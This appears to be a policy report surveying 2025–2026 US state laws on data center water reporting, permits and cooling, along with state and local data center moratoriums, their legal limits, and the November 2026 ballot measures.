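Company pledges can have the same problem. Thorsberg's *Illinois fails to pass landmark act* reports that Google plans to replenish more freshwater than it consumes by 2030, through 165 projects in 97 US watersheds. Water restored in one watershed doesn't refill an aquifer in another, so Google could meet its goal while a town that hosts one of its data centers runs short of water.

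Few state proposals deal with indirect water use, which is the water used to generate a data center's electricity. A data center that switches from evaporative to dry cooling may need more electricity, which can move some of its water use to a power plant many miles away. The switch may still benefit a town with a falling water table.

### Disclosure and annual reports

Utah's HB 76 requires a city or county to notify two state water agencies and the local water provider before approving a large data center. Between 90 and 360 days before construction begins, the operator must notify the water provider in writing of its expected water needs. The operator must also send the state an estimate of its annual withdrawals and any plans for treating discharges or reusing water.

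The operator's deadline for filing an estimate depends on when construction starts, not on the local vote, so officials could approve a project before the developer has filed one.

California's AB 2619, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, may avoid that problem. In the June version that Anderson and Stellato quote, a data center had to give its water supplier an estimate of its water use before applying for a business license or permit. The operator had to make the estimate under penalty of perjury and include water use for the highest day, the highest month and an average year.

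The highest day of water use matters because a water system must be able to meet peak demand, which an annual total can hide. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) checked bills for any mention of peak or maximum use and found none in the March version of AB 1577, another California bill that Newsom later signed.

Once a Utah data center is running, its operator must report how much water it actually withdrew each calendar year. The state publishes the figures for each site by September 1. An operator that ignores a notice to file faces a fine of up to $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is trivial for a company building a large campus. Pennsylvania's fine for a missing report is $10,000 a day.

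New Jersey's new law requires more detail. The bill that reached the governor required twice-yearly reports on total and peak daily water use, the source of the water, and whether it was drinkable or reclaimed. It also required data centers on a public water system to provide any service agreement they had signed with that system.

### Permits, supply and cooling

Florida's SB 484 creates separate permit rules for large data centers. State water officials "may not issue a permit" if the proposed use would harm local water resources or violate local zoning. They must also hold a hearing before approving an application. Applicants requesting 100,000 gallons a day or more must submit a water conservation plan that includes recycling cooling water and repairing leaks.

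The same law requires a form of proof of supply, in which the applicant must show that its use "will not interfere with any presently existing legal use of water". California's AB 2469 was also signed in September. As the Western States Water Council described the bill in June, it would have stopped local governments from approving permits that increased peak water use without a strict supply assessment. In critically overdrawn groundwater basins, developers would have had to prove that their projects had no net effect on the local supply.

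Florida officials also "shall require the use of reclaimed water" for all or part of a data center's supply if it is suitable, affordable and technically feasible. But the requirement applies only where reclaimed-water pipes with enough capacity already reach the property line, so a developer can avoid it by choosing a site without them.

Idaho's HB 895 comes closest to a ban on evaporative cooling. A data center whose construction starts after June 2026 "may not use water for cooling purposes as a consumptive use". But the rule exempts water from municipal and district systems, and nearly all US data centers use public water. So the law will probably do more to keep data centers from drilling wells or buying farmers' water rights than to reduce the water they evaporate.

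HB 895 also affects new water rights. Idaho, like most western states, follows prior appropriation, under which the oldest water rights have the first claim in a shortage. The legislature declared that data centers' water needs conflict with the local public interest and wants the state's water director to consider that finding when a data center applies for a new right or asks to transfer an existing one. Anderson and Stellato think other western states could copy this approach, but they note it may have little effect on data centers that use city water.

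Oklahoma's rule, which treats high-consumption cooling as waste, applies only to groundwater. A data center with an evaporative tower could draw water from a river or reservoir without breaking that rule.

Several stricter rules had been proposed but not enacted when Anderson and Stellato finished their survey in June. An Iowa bill would have set a water-efficiency standard of 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour for expanded or renovated sites. Tennessee's HB 2392 would have required a state permit to operate any data center and given priority to residential water needs. A South Carolina bill called for cooling systems with no net water withdrawal and made operators strictly liable for environmental damage, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

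Missouri's HB 3364 would have charged very large water users rates that reflected their share of the system's costs, as large-load tariffs are meant to do for electricity. None of the enacted laws in the survey does this, although a new treatment plant can leave other customers with unpaid costs, just as a new substation can.

Some local utilities already have stricter water rules than their states. Under its guide for large customers, Aurora Water, near Denver, refuses to serve the largest and least efficient users, but is open to discussing conservation measures that could move an applicant into an allowed category.

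### How Minnesota's HF 16 works

Minnesota already required a permit for anyone withdrawing more than 10,000 gallons of water a day or 1 million gallons a year, according to the state's Department of Natural Resources (Minnesota DNR). In 2025, HF 16 added rules for data centers that expect to consume more than 100 million gallons a year. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 12--H.F.No. 16* defines data centers as facilities designed to draw at least 100 MW of power, so the 2025 rules apply only to projects that meet both the water and power thresholds.

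A developer can contact the department about a project before applying for a permit. The department may ask for a description of the project, the expected water source, any temperature or quality requirements, and estimated use on the peak day, in the peak month and in an average year. It must then reply in writing and describe possible limits on the supply at each proposed site. A developer could therefore learn that a site has too little water before buying land there. The public can't see these exchanges, because the law classifies them as nonpublic data.

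A favorable reply is not a permit. The developer still has to go through the ordinary permit process and any environmental review.

At the permit stage, the department "shall ensure" that the project adequately protects public health, safety and welfare. The department must also address conflicts with other water users and make sure that conservation measures, such as closed-loop cooling and reclaimed water, are "reasonably considered". Under that wording, a developer could consider closed-loop cooling and reject it, but the department says permit conditions may require conservation practices.

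The rules also cover data centers that buy city water, which Idaho's do not. If a city plans to supply more than 100 million gallons a year to a data center under its existing permit, the department must apply the same conditions to the city's permit. Miller's guide for city officials, *Water Law Changes Affect Data Centers*, explains that cities may have to carry out those conditions themselves.

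The department may also require an aquifer test, in which the applicant pumps a well for at least 72 hours and measures how far the water level drops in nearby wells. HF 16 requires a test only if the department's commissioner decides the results are necessary to protect the public. The department processes about 400 groundwater applications a year and typically requires two to six tests.

After a site opens, the permit holder must measure its water use every month and report it every year. Minnesota ranks industrial users, including data centers, fifth in priority, so the state can restrict them in a shortage to protect households. Miller says this ranking applies even when a data center gets its water from a city.

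Jim Berg, a former hydrogeologist at the department, has argued that large industrial users can get around the ranking by drawing from domestic supplies, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *Minnesotans Testify About the Need for a Large-Scale (Data Center) Water Permit*. Miller's reading resolves that objection in theory, but in practice a city would have to cut off a major customer, and perhaps a major taxpayer, while still serving everyone else.

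### What the thresholds let through

If a data center's computers draw a constant 100 MW, they use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If its cooling towers evaporate 1.8 liters of water for each of those kilowatt-hours, they evaporate 4.32 million liters (about 1.14 million gallons) a day, or about 417 million gallons a year. The 1.8-liter rate is plausible for a site that relies on evaporation all year, since removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters.

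The table compares this site with the triggers in six laws and bills. Utah's trigger comes from the Western States Water Council, and the others come from Anderson and Stellato and from the Minnesota Legislature.

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Equivalent in gallons a day | Covers the example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 76 | Enacted | 75 acre-feet a year, or more than 10,000 square feet | 67,000 | Yes |
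| Florida SB 484, conservation plan | Enacted | 100,000 gallons a day | 100,000 | Yes |
| Minnesota HF 16 | Enacted | More than 100 million gallons a year, and at least 100 MW | 274,000 | Yes |
| South Carolina SB 724, annual reports | Bill | 3 million gallons a month | 100,000 | Yes |
| Vermont H.727, extra assessment | Vetoed | More than 150,000 gallons a day of surface water | 150,000 | Only if it uses surface water |
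| Missouri HB 3364, industrial permit | Bill | More than 2 million gallons a day, averaged over a month | 2 million | No |

The example's water use is four times Minnesota's trigger and 17 times Utah's. But many large data centers use far less. At the International Energy Agency's average of 190,000 gallons a day, a 100 MW data center would consume 69 million gallons a year on site. It would have to report in Utah but fall below Minnesota's trigger.

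Minnesota's power threshold also exempts some large water users from HF 16's water rules. A 90 MW site with the same cooling system would fall below the threshold but evaporate about 375 million gallons a year. It would still need an ordinary permit if it pumped its own water.

An annual trigger can also miss a data center that uses water only in summer. A site that evaporates 750,000 gallons a day for 120 days and none for the rest of the year would use 90 million gallons, too little to trigger HF 16, but it could strain a small town's supply all summer. An earlier Minnesota bill would have covered this site because it included projects using more than 250,000 gallons a day (Taylor, 2025, *Bill Summary H.F. 3007*).

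A low threshold makes sense for a reporting rule, because a report is little work for a small data center. A state has more reason to save detailed permit reviews for the biggest users, but 100 million gallons a year is a lot for a town with a few wells. Wisconsin's AB 722 would have accounted for local conditions by requiring a water utility to notify the state when one customer expected to use 25 percent of the utility's total.

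### Should water figures be public?

The governors of New Jersey and California both vetoed water reporting bills in 2025. New Jersey's Phil Murphy proposed anonymizing each data center's figures to protect proprietary information and address security concerns, according to E&E News' *States push to end secrecy over data center water use*. California's Gavin Newsom objected to "rigid reporting requirements" that might have unintended effects on the industry.

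The concern about business secrets has some basis. A competitor that knew a site's water use and type of cooling could reverse the calculation above to estimate how much computing the site does. Details about pipes and wells could also help someone who wanted to damage them.

Supporters of disclosure argue that governments need data on demand to plan for it. The National Caucus of Environmental Legislators, or NCEL (2026), says that a lack of public data limits state oversight and that nondisclosure agreements make the problem worse. A Georgia bill would have barred local governments from signing agreements that hide a data center's water or electricity use. In The Dalles, residents learned how much water Google was using only when reports became public.

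States have resolved the dispute differently. Utah publishes each new large data center's water withdrawals separately. Minnesota keeps early discussions private but requires permit holders to report their water use later. Illinois's SB 2181, a failed reporting bill separate from the POWER Act, would have made only aggregated and anonymized data public.

Utah's approach is more useful to residents. A town can't learn from a statewide total whether its own supply is at risk, and anonymizing a local figure is pointless where there is only one data center. States could withhold the location of pipes and wells and still disclose how much water a site uses. The business argument is also weaker for projects whose developers have already announced their size in megawatts.

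Even complete public reports don't limit water use. Under HB 76's reporting rules, a Utah operator that doubled its withdrawals would face a penalty only if it failed to file its report. Reports can lead to limits if a utility refuses to expand service or lawmakers later set a standard.

### Why Illinois's POWER Act stalled

Illinois's Protecting Our Water and Energy Resources (POWER) Act would have combined water and electricity rules. State Senator Ram Villivalam filed the Senate version on February 6, 2026. It called for annual energy and water reports to the state's utility commission, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4016* (2026). Developers would also have had to submit water management plans to the Illinois Water Survey, a research group connected to the University of Illinois.

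The bill's other, more ambitious provisions would have required data centers to pay for their own renewable power and sign community benefit agreements, according to Hytrek (2026), in *POWER Act data center regulation won't move forward this spring*. The bill would also have barred them from signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments, Cities 92.9 reported.

The Illinois House held four hearings, but lawmakers ran out of time before the spring session ended on May 31. Carol Ammons, who chairs the House energy committee, wanted at least one more hearing. House Majority Leader Robyn Gabel, the bill's lead House sponsor, said, "The sentiment was that we weren't quite ready," according to Route Fifty's *Illinois is 'not quite ready' to pass data center regulations* (2026).

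At the hearings, lawmakers heard warnings that strict rules could drive developers out of Illinois and cost communities tax revenue. Hytrek does not say who gave those warnings or name a group that opposed the whole bill. Lawmakers expected the data center lobby, labor unions, utilities and energy advocates to join later negotiations. Supporters complained that Governor JB Pritzker had done little to advance the bill beyond a few public statements. Democrats control both chambers and the governor's office, so a partisan split doesn't explain why the bill failed.

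After the session, Pritzker paused tax incentives for data centers and said he would push for higher electricity rates for them in the fall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). In October, he expected a bill to be ready for the fall veto session, a short sitting when lawmakers reconsider vetoed bills and take up other business. By early November, Gabel thought January was more likely, according to Talamonti's *House leader 'hoping' to pass data center bill in January* (2026).

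Negotiations broke down during the veto session, according to *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026). Villivalam is also sponsoring a second data center bill, which environmental advocates call "skinny". *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) reported on December 4 that the last chance to pass the POWER Act would be the January lame-duck session, the outgoing legislature's final meeting.

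## What moratoriums are in force, and how are they adopted?

The governors of New York and Texas have each ordered a statewide pause. New York has withheld state environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW since July 2026. In August, Texas stopped approving data center connections to its main power grid until an audit is complete, and that pause appears to have lasted into December. No state has enacted a moratorium by law, although New York's legislature has passed one that the governor could still sign. Counties, cities and towns have adopted many more moratoriums, commonly lasting six months to two years.

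### How a local government adopts a moratorium

A county or city needs legal authority to impose a moratorium on applications. Some states grant that authority by statute, and elsewhere local officials rely on home rule or their general zoning power. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to adopt one and threatened legal action, according to News From The States' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).

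A local government that lacks the power or the votes to adopt a moratorium can still pass a resolution. In June 2026, St. Lawrence County, New York, affirmed local authority over siting and urged its municipalities to consider moratoriums, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). In August, Jefferson, Texas, passed a resolution opposing data center development. Neither resolution stops a developer from applying for a permit.

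A binding moratorium is usually an ordinance that opens with findings, which describe the problem and explain why existing rules can't deal with it. For example, the zoning code might not mention data centers, or the town's wells might be too small to supply one. Findings matter most if a developer sues, because a judge will want to know whether officials were planning or just blocking one unpopular applicant.

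Zoning changes normally require public notice and a hearing, which gives developers weeks to file applications under the old rules. Many states therefore let local officials adopt an emergency halt immediately, often requiring a supermajority vote. In Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, the board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium at its May 7, 2026, meeting. More than 350 residents had come to oppose a 300 MW data center proposed for a 120-acre campus.

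The ordinance also has to specify what stops. Officials might refuse to accept applications, or they might accept them and delay the decision, which lets a developer keep its place in line. The ordinance's definition of a data center determines which projects it covers. Cleveland's pause covers only new standalone data centers, so a hospital could presumably still put a server room in its own building.

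Moratoriums often exempt repairs, small facilities and projects that already have approval. In many states, a developer who holds a valid permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it has a vested right to finish under the old rules. A town that waits until construction starts to adopt a moratorium may therefore be unable to stop the project that prompted it.

During a moratorium, planning staff or a committee study the issue and draft permanent rules, which go through the usual hearing and vote. The new rules might allow data centers only in industrial districts, make them a conditional use, or ban them. If the draft isn't ready in time, officials can extend the moratorium where state law allows.

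### State limits on length

State laws differ a lot on how long a local moratorium may last and what officials must show to extend it. The table gives the general rules in four states' land-use statutes.

| State | First term | Extensions | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 10 months and 15 days, then one year | Four-fifths vote and a finding of an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare |
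| Maine | 180 days | Further periods of up to 180 days | Notice, a hearing, and findings that the problem persists and the town is making reasonable progress |
| New Jersey | Six months | None | A health professional's written opinion that residents face a clear and imminent danger |
| Washington | Six months, or one year with a work plan | Further six-month periods | A hearing and findings before each renewal |

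California limits moratoriums to two years in total. Maine and Washington set no overall maximum, but officials must justify the delay to the public every few months. New Jersey nearly prohibits moratoriums. A town there must show an imminent danger to health, which would be hard to do for a proposed data center, however much it might raise electricity bills.

### When a temporary halt becomes a taking

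The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a severe enough land-use rule can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered whether a moratorium automatically counts as one.

A regional agency stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners demanded compensation, citing a 1992 Supreme Court decision that a permanent rule is a taking if it leaves the owner with no economic use of the land. The justices refused, 6 to 3, to extend that principle to temporary halts. The majority reasoned that a building lot's value comes from many years of use and recovers when the halt ends.

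Landowners can still win, but only on the facts of their own case. A court weighs how much money the owner lost, how far the halt upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what the government was trying to do. The majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism" but set no maximum. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that the agency had actually kept owners from building for almost six years, and that the government should not avoid paying by calling a ban temporary.

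A data center moratorium is easier to defend than the one at Lake Tahoe because it blocks only one use of the land. The owner can still farm it or build a warehouse. A developer who paid a high price for a site where data centers were allowed by right would have a better claim than a farmer who hoped to sell to a developer. Even so, state limits on how long a moratorium can last will often be a bigger obstacle to a long one than the Constitution.

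### How many local moratoriums are there?

Nobody has published a firm count of the data center moratoriums now in force. Of the two best totals, Bommarito's count of at least 222 moratoriums in April 2026 includes some halts on solar farms and battery storage, and Heatmap's August count of more than 530 local laws includes permanent rules.

A tracker that adds new moratoriums without removing expired ones will overstate the number in force. For example, a six-month moratorium adopted in April would have ended in October unless officials extended it. The examples below show how much expiry dates vary.

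| Place | Adopted | Length | Original term ends | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Charles, Missouri | August 2025 | One year | August 2026 | News From The States |
| Fulton County, Indiana | March 2026 | One year | March 2027 | News From The States |
| Lysander, New York | May 7, 2026 | Six months | November 2026 | Rockefeller Institute of Government |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30, 2026 | 18 months | December 2027 | Data Center Watch |
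| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3, 2026 | Six months | February 2027 | Data Center Watch |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10, 2026 | More than five years | End of 2031 | Data Center Watch |

### Halts adopted before a project arrives

Unlike Lysander, which acted against a specific proposal, a growing number of places now adopt moratoriums before anyone proposes a data center. Data Center Watch describes Santa Fe County's moratorium as the first preemptive one in New Mexico. It stops new construction while the county writes land-use regulations and environmental standards.

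Harpersville had no data center proposal either, but developers had approached neighboring communities. Its six-month moratorium should be long enough for a small town to define data centers in its zoning code and decide where to allow them. A careful study of groundwater or the local grid could easily take longer.

Independence County also had no specific project. Officials there cited the limited local water supply and stopped data centers through 2031, about twice as long as the halt at Lake Tahoe. A moratorium needs an active planning process behind it, and writing a zoning ordinance doesn't take five years. The county could defend the length more easily if it tied the end date to a plan for new water supplies.

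In September 2026, one Kentucky county became the first in the state to ban data center construction permanently. Unlike with a moratorium, officials don't have to renew the ban, and residents don't have to watch for it to expire. But the county gives up the legal advantage of a temporary halt, since it can no longer argue that landowners will regain that use of their land. A later county government could still repeal the ban.

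In all these places, acting early lets officials write rules before an applicant is waiting for an answer and before any developer has spent money that might support a claim to vested rights. But officials have to guess what kind of project might come. A county that plans for a 50 MW building may have rules poorly suited to a 1,000 MW campus with its own gas plant.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

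Voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on November 3, 2026, according to the Ballotpedia summary *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

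| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Defeated |
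| Rezoning or permission for data centers on specific land | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood | 1 | Defeated |

Only three of the 41 measures were moratoriums, all in Maine, where state law limits a moratorium's first term to 180 days. Bans were much more common. Nine measures, including all seven in Illinois, were non-binding, so their results put pressure on officials without changing any rules.

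Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, a Newsweek article (Trapnell, 2026), reports that voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. It also lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three full bans. The counts probably differ because Ballotpedia classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

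Some measures require voters to approve individual projects, even those that meet every zoning standard. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, adopted a similar requirement for a proposed data center site, which applies if the development costs more than $450 million.

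The results are strong evidence of opposition in the places that voted, but those places aren't typical, because local measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organized or officials face a dispute. A statewide poll by Bowling Green State University in October is better evidence for Ohio as a whole. Trapnell reports that it found 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

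Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests held earlier in 2026. In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to hold two votes on bonds for data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to hold one on a ban.

### New York's order and New York's bill

Governor Kathy Hochul imposed New York's moratorium through Executive Order No. 62, signed on July 14, 2026. The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to withhold any discretionary permit, approval or license for building or expanding a covered data center, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026). A permit is discretionary if the agency must use judgment in deciding whether to issue it. The pause lasts up to a year, while DEC and the state's Department of Public Service write new standards.

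The order stops state environmental permits, not construction itself. A developer that already has its permits can presumably keep building, and a town can continue reviewing a site plan. But the order can delay a project that has every local approval if it still needs a state air permit.

New York's grid operator had nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests in its queue as of May 2026, more than 8,000 MW of which had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many of those projects may never be built, and the permit pause may delay some developers only slightly. A proposed 300 MW data center in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was already on hold in June because of the grid operator's backlog, the Rockefeller Institute reports.

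By late September, the state had released guidelines on data center development, but they don't end the pause. The order's one-year limit runs to July 2027.

The legislature's broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, would halt state permits for data centers above 20 MW for a year and make utilities put large data centers in a separate service class. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, also lists labor protections and new rate classes for water among its provisions, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. An earlier version would have halted development for three years.

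The bill calls for DEC to write a statewide report on data centers' energy use, water use and effect on rates. Accounts of its timing conflict. The North Dakota Legislature says DEC must prepare the report before the moratorium lifts. The Rockefeller Institute says it is due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, which is at least six months after a one-year halt would end. If the Institute's account is right, developers could start getting permits again before the state had finished the study meant to guide it.

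In New York, the legislature can wait months before sending a bill it has passed to the governor. The moratorium bill had not yet reached Hochul on December 2, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, Inside Climate News). Many upstate residents and environmental advocates want Hochul to sign it. If she signed in December and the halt started at once, it would cover smaller projects than her order does and last about five months longer. A statute would also be harder to undo than her order.

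### Maine's vetoed bill

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium. LD 307 would have stopped new data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027 and created a council to study the grid and electricity rates. The House gave final approval on April 8, 2026, and the Senate on April 14, with most Democrats in favor and most Republicans opposed, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026).

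Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24 because it didn't exempt one project, a data center planned for a closed paper mill in the rural town of Jay. She had said on April 10 that the project had to be exempt, but lawmakers didn't adopt an amendment to exempt it. Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one with that exemption.

An exemption for Jay would have left the rest of the moratorium in place, and it would still have applied to a project at a former air force base in Limestone. By refusing the exemption, the bill's supporters lost an 18-month statewide halt over a single site. They had some reason to refuse, because other developers would have asked for the same treatment. After the veto, the decision returned to Maine's towns, where voters approved three local moratoriums and a partial ban in November.

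### Texas's pause on grid connections

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's utility commission and ERCOT, its main grid operator, to audit data centers seeking to connect to the grid. He did this by letter rather than by statute or formal executive order. No such project may move forward until the audit is finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). In June, Abbott had already told the commission to make data centers pay for the electric infrastructure they need.

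Each project must disclose its owners, its tax breaks and other public aid, and its expected electricity and water use. It must also describe its cooling system, any power plant it plans to build, and its measures to limit noise, light and traffic. ERCOT will refuse to connect a project that doesn't comply. The letter includes a question about setbacks from neighbors but doesn't set a minimum distance.

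ERCOT had more than 474,000 MW of connection requests, over five times its record peak demand, and about 90 percent were for data centers. ERCOT officials told the commission in mid-August that the audit would cover a much smaller group of about 250 to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). These projects belong to "Batch Zero", the first group that ERCOT will study together instead of one by one. They account for some 200,000 MW of future demand, an average of roughly 700 MW each.

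ERCOT had already planned to spot-check those projects. Abbott's letter moved the checks to the start of the process and added some requirements. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to slow data center growth and that industry leaders praised it.

Abbott later wrote that his directive had "halted up to 1,800 data center projects" (quoted in *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*, Perrotta, 2026). That is roughly the size of ERCOT's whole queue. Most of those projects were not in Batch Zero and would have been waiting anyway, so 250 to 300 is a better estimate of how many the audit directly delayed. The pause doesn't apply to data centers that generate all their own power or to those outside ERCOT's grid, such as in El Paso.

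The audit seems to have grown since August. In September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT had aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*), and officials warned that the pause could affect its long-term forecast of electricity demand. News coverage through early December doesn't report a completed audit or an end to the pause.

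When Texas lawmakers meet in January 2027, the utility commission will probably ask them for more authority over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Democrats won a majority in the Texas House in November, Bonatesta reports, so a bill would need votes from both parties.

### Other statewide proposals

State legislators use the word "moratorium" loosely, as the Rockefeller Institute's June list of 14 state moratorium bills shows. Virginia's bill would have covered data centers as small as 1 MW, while the bills in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW. New Hampshire's bill proposed a one-year halt, and Vermont's proposed one lasting until 2030. South Carolina's had no end date and would have stopped local approvals until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework".

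By July, moratorium bills had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin, according to the North Dakota Legislature. Michigan's moratorium legislation faced opposition from Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who was against any effort to block data center development.

### Arguments for pausing

Supporters mainly argue that governments need time to write rules before large projects get permits. Gonzalez called a pause reasonable and said legislators had a responsibility to "have a plan" (WXXI News, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Hochul cited higher utility bills, strained water supplies and noise as her reasons for acting (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026).

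New rules often do not apply to existing projects. Minnesota's 2025 electricity law, for instance, exempts agreements that utilities and large customers had already signed. If a state keeps approving projects while it spends a year writing a tariff, its largest data centers may not be subject to that tariff.

Environmental groups add that utilities could build power plants for data centers that never open, an argument Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* makes for New York's bill. But a pause on permits protects customers only while it lasts. After that, they depend on minimum payments, collateral and exit fees, which a utility commission can require without stopping construction, as Oregon's did when it adopted its tariff.

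Residents' complaints are often more local. Hundreds of people came to a June meeting in Tonawanda because of a data center planned for a former coke plant, and one compared it to Love Canal, the nearby neighborhood built on buried toxic waste. Some asked for a state moratorium so they could learn how similar projects had affected other communities. That is a good reason for a short delay, since evidence from operating sites exists and a part-time town board may need months to collect it.

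US Senator Bernie Sanders has the much broader goal of slowing AI itself. In *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, he told Long and Webb (2026) that his reasons are AI's possible effects on jobs, privacy and children's mental health, as well as "existential threats". He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a nationwide pause. A state moratorium is a weak tool for slowing AI because developers can build in another state.

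### Arguments against pausing

The main economic objection to moratoriums is that developers may build elsewhere. The Business Council of New York State said the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates" would significantly harm economic development, according to News From The States. Industry representatives worry that even a temporary halt will make data center companies feel unwelcome. Developers also can't be sure that a one-year pause will end on time.

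Construction unions have a narrower objection. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, opposed only the bill's 12-month freeze, because it would take work from his members. The union had spent years training people to build and maintain data centers. A pipefitter loses a year's pay even if the freeze only postpones those jobs, as supporters can argue, and New York loses the jobs entirely if the developer leaves the state.

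Mills raised a similar concern about Jay, where a data center might have replaced some of the business lost with the paper mill. This is a stronger argument for an exemption than for having no moratorium, and Mills treated it as a reason for an exemption.

Some opponents think a pause would help China. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". That objection is stronger against a national halt than against New York's, because developers can still build in the other 49 states. It would be stronger if many large states stopped at once. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry was the precedent New York had set.

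Republicans in Congress have mostly preferred voluntary pledges to protect other electricity customers, but some Republicans have backed pauses. Representative Nancy Mace supported one in South Carolina, and Governor Greg Abbott ordered one in Texas.

A local moratorium is easiest to justify when a town has no data center rules, sets a deadline and assigns someone to write them. Statewide pauses are harder to justify because a legislature or utility commission can usually change electricity prices and reporting requirements while the state keeps issuing permits. They make more sense when many large projects are close to approval, since these could secure their terms before the new rules apply.

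## What happens when state rules and local moratoriums meet?

Most state data center rules and local moratoriums can apply to the same project without conflict, because the state rules usually govern electricity or water and the moratoriums govern land use. West Virginia is the clearest exception, because its legislature has taken away local governments' power to stop data centers that the state certifies. Texas counties never had much power to stop data centers. The county that appears to have been the first in Texas to adopt a moratorium repealed it in June 2026, eight days after a developer sued for $100 million.

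### Where state law leaves local power alone

A developer can comply with every state rule and still have to wait for a county's moratorium to end. An electricity tariff sets what a data center pays for power, but neither a tariff nor a water reporting rule such as Utah's gives the developer a right to build.

State rules can make that wait more expensive. Suppose a developer has reserved 150 MW for a data center at $15 per kilowatt per month, with a 90 percent minimum payment like Portland General Electric's. If payments started on schedule and the contract made no allowance for local delays, a one-year moratorium would cost the developer $24.3 million for power it couldn't use. The developer could get local approval before signing with the utility, but it might lose its place in line for power.

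### Florida's protection of local zoning

Some legislatures have written local power into their data center laws. South Dakota's SB 135 preserves local authority to regulate, limit or prohibit data centers, according to McGuireWoods. Florida's SB 484 is less direct, providing that local governments "shall maintain the authority" over planning and land development "granted by law" for customers with a peak demand of 50 MW or more (Florida Legislature, *An act relating to data centers*, 2026). The statute doesn't mention refusals or moratoriums, though WUSF (2026) described it as reinforcing local governments' ability to refuse data centers.

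The words "granted by law" matter because another statute had already limited local power. Florida passed SB 180 in 2025 to speed up rebuilding after hurricanes. It exposes local governments to lawsuits if their rules are too "restrictive or burdensome" toward development, according to WUSF's *Pinellas commissioner seeks to block data centers despite state law* (2026). Pinellas County Commissioner Kathleen Peters wanted to ban data centers, but SB 180 limited the county's power to do so. In 2026, the state Senate passed a bill to correct the problem, but the House did not.

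SB 484 doesn't mention SB 180. A developer could argue that "maintain" means local governments keep only the powers that SB 180 left them. A county could reply that the sentence would then change nothing, and that courts often prefer a later, more specific law to an earlier, general one. After Governor Ron DeSantis signed SB 484, Pinellas officials were waiting for legal opinions on whether it restored their control, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*. Even if it did, the sentence covers only large loads, so a county can't rely on it to halt data centers below 50 MW.

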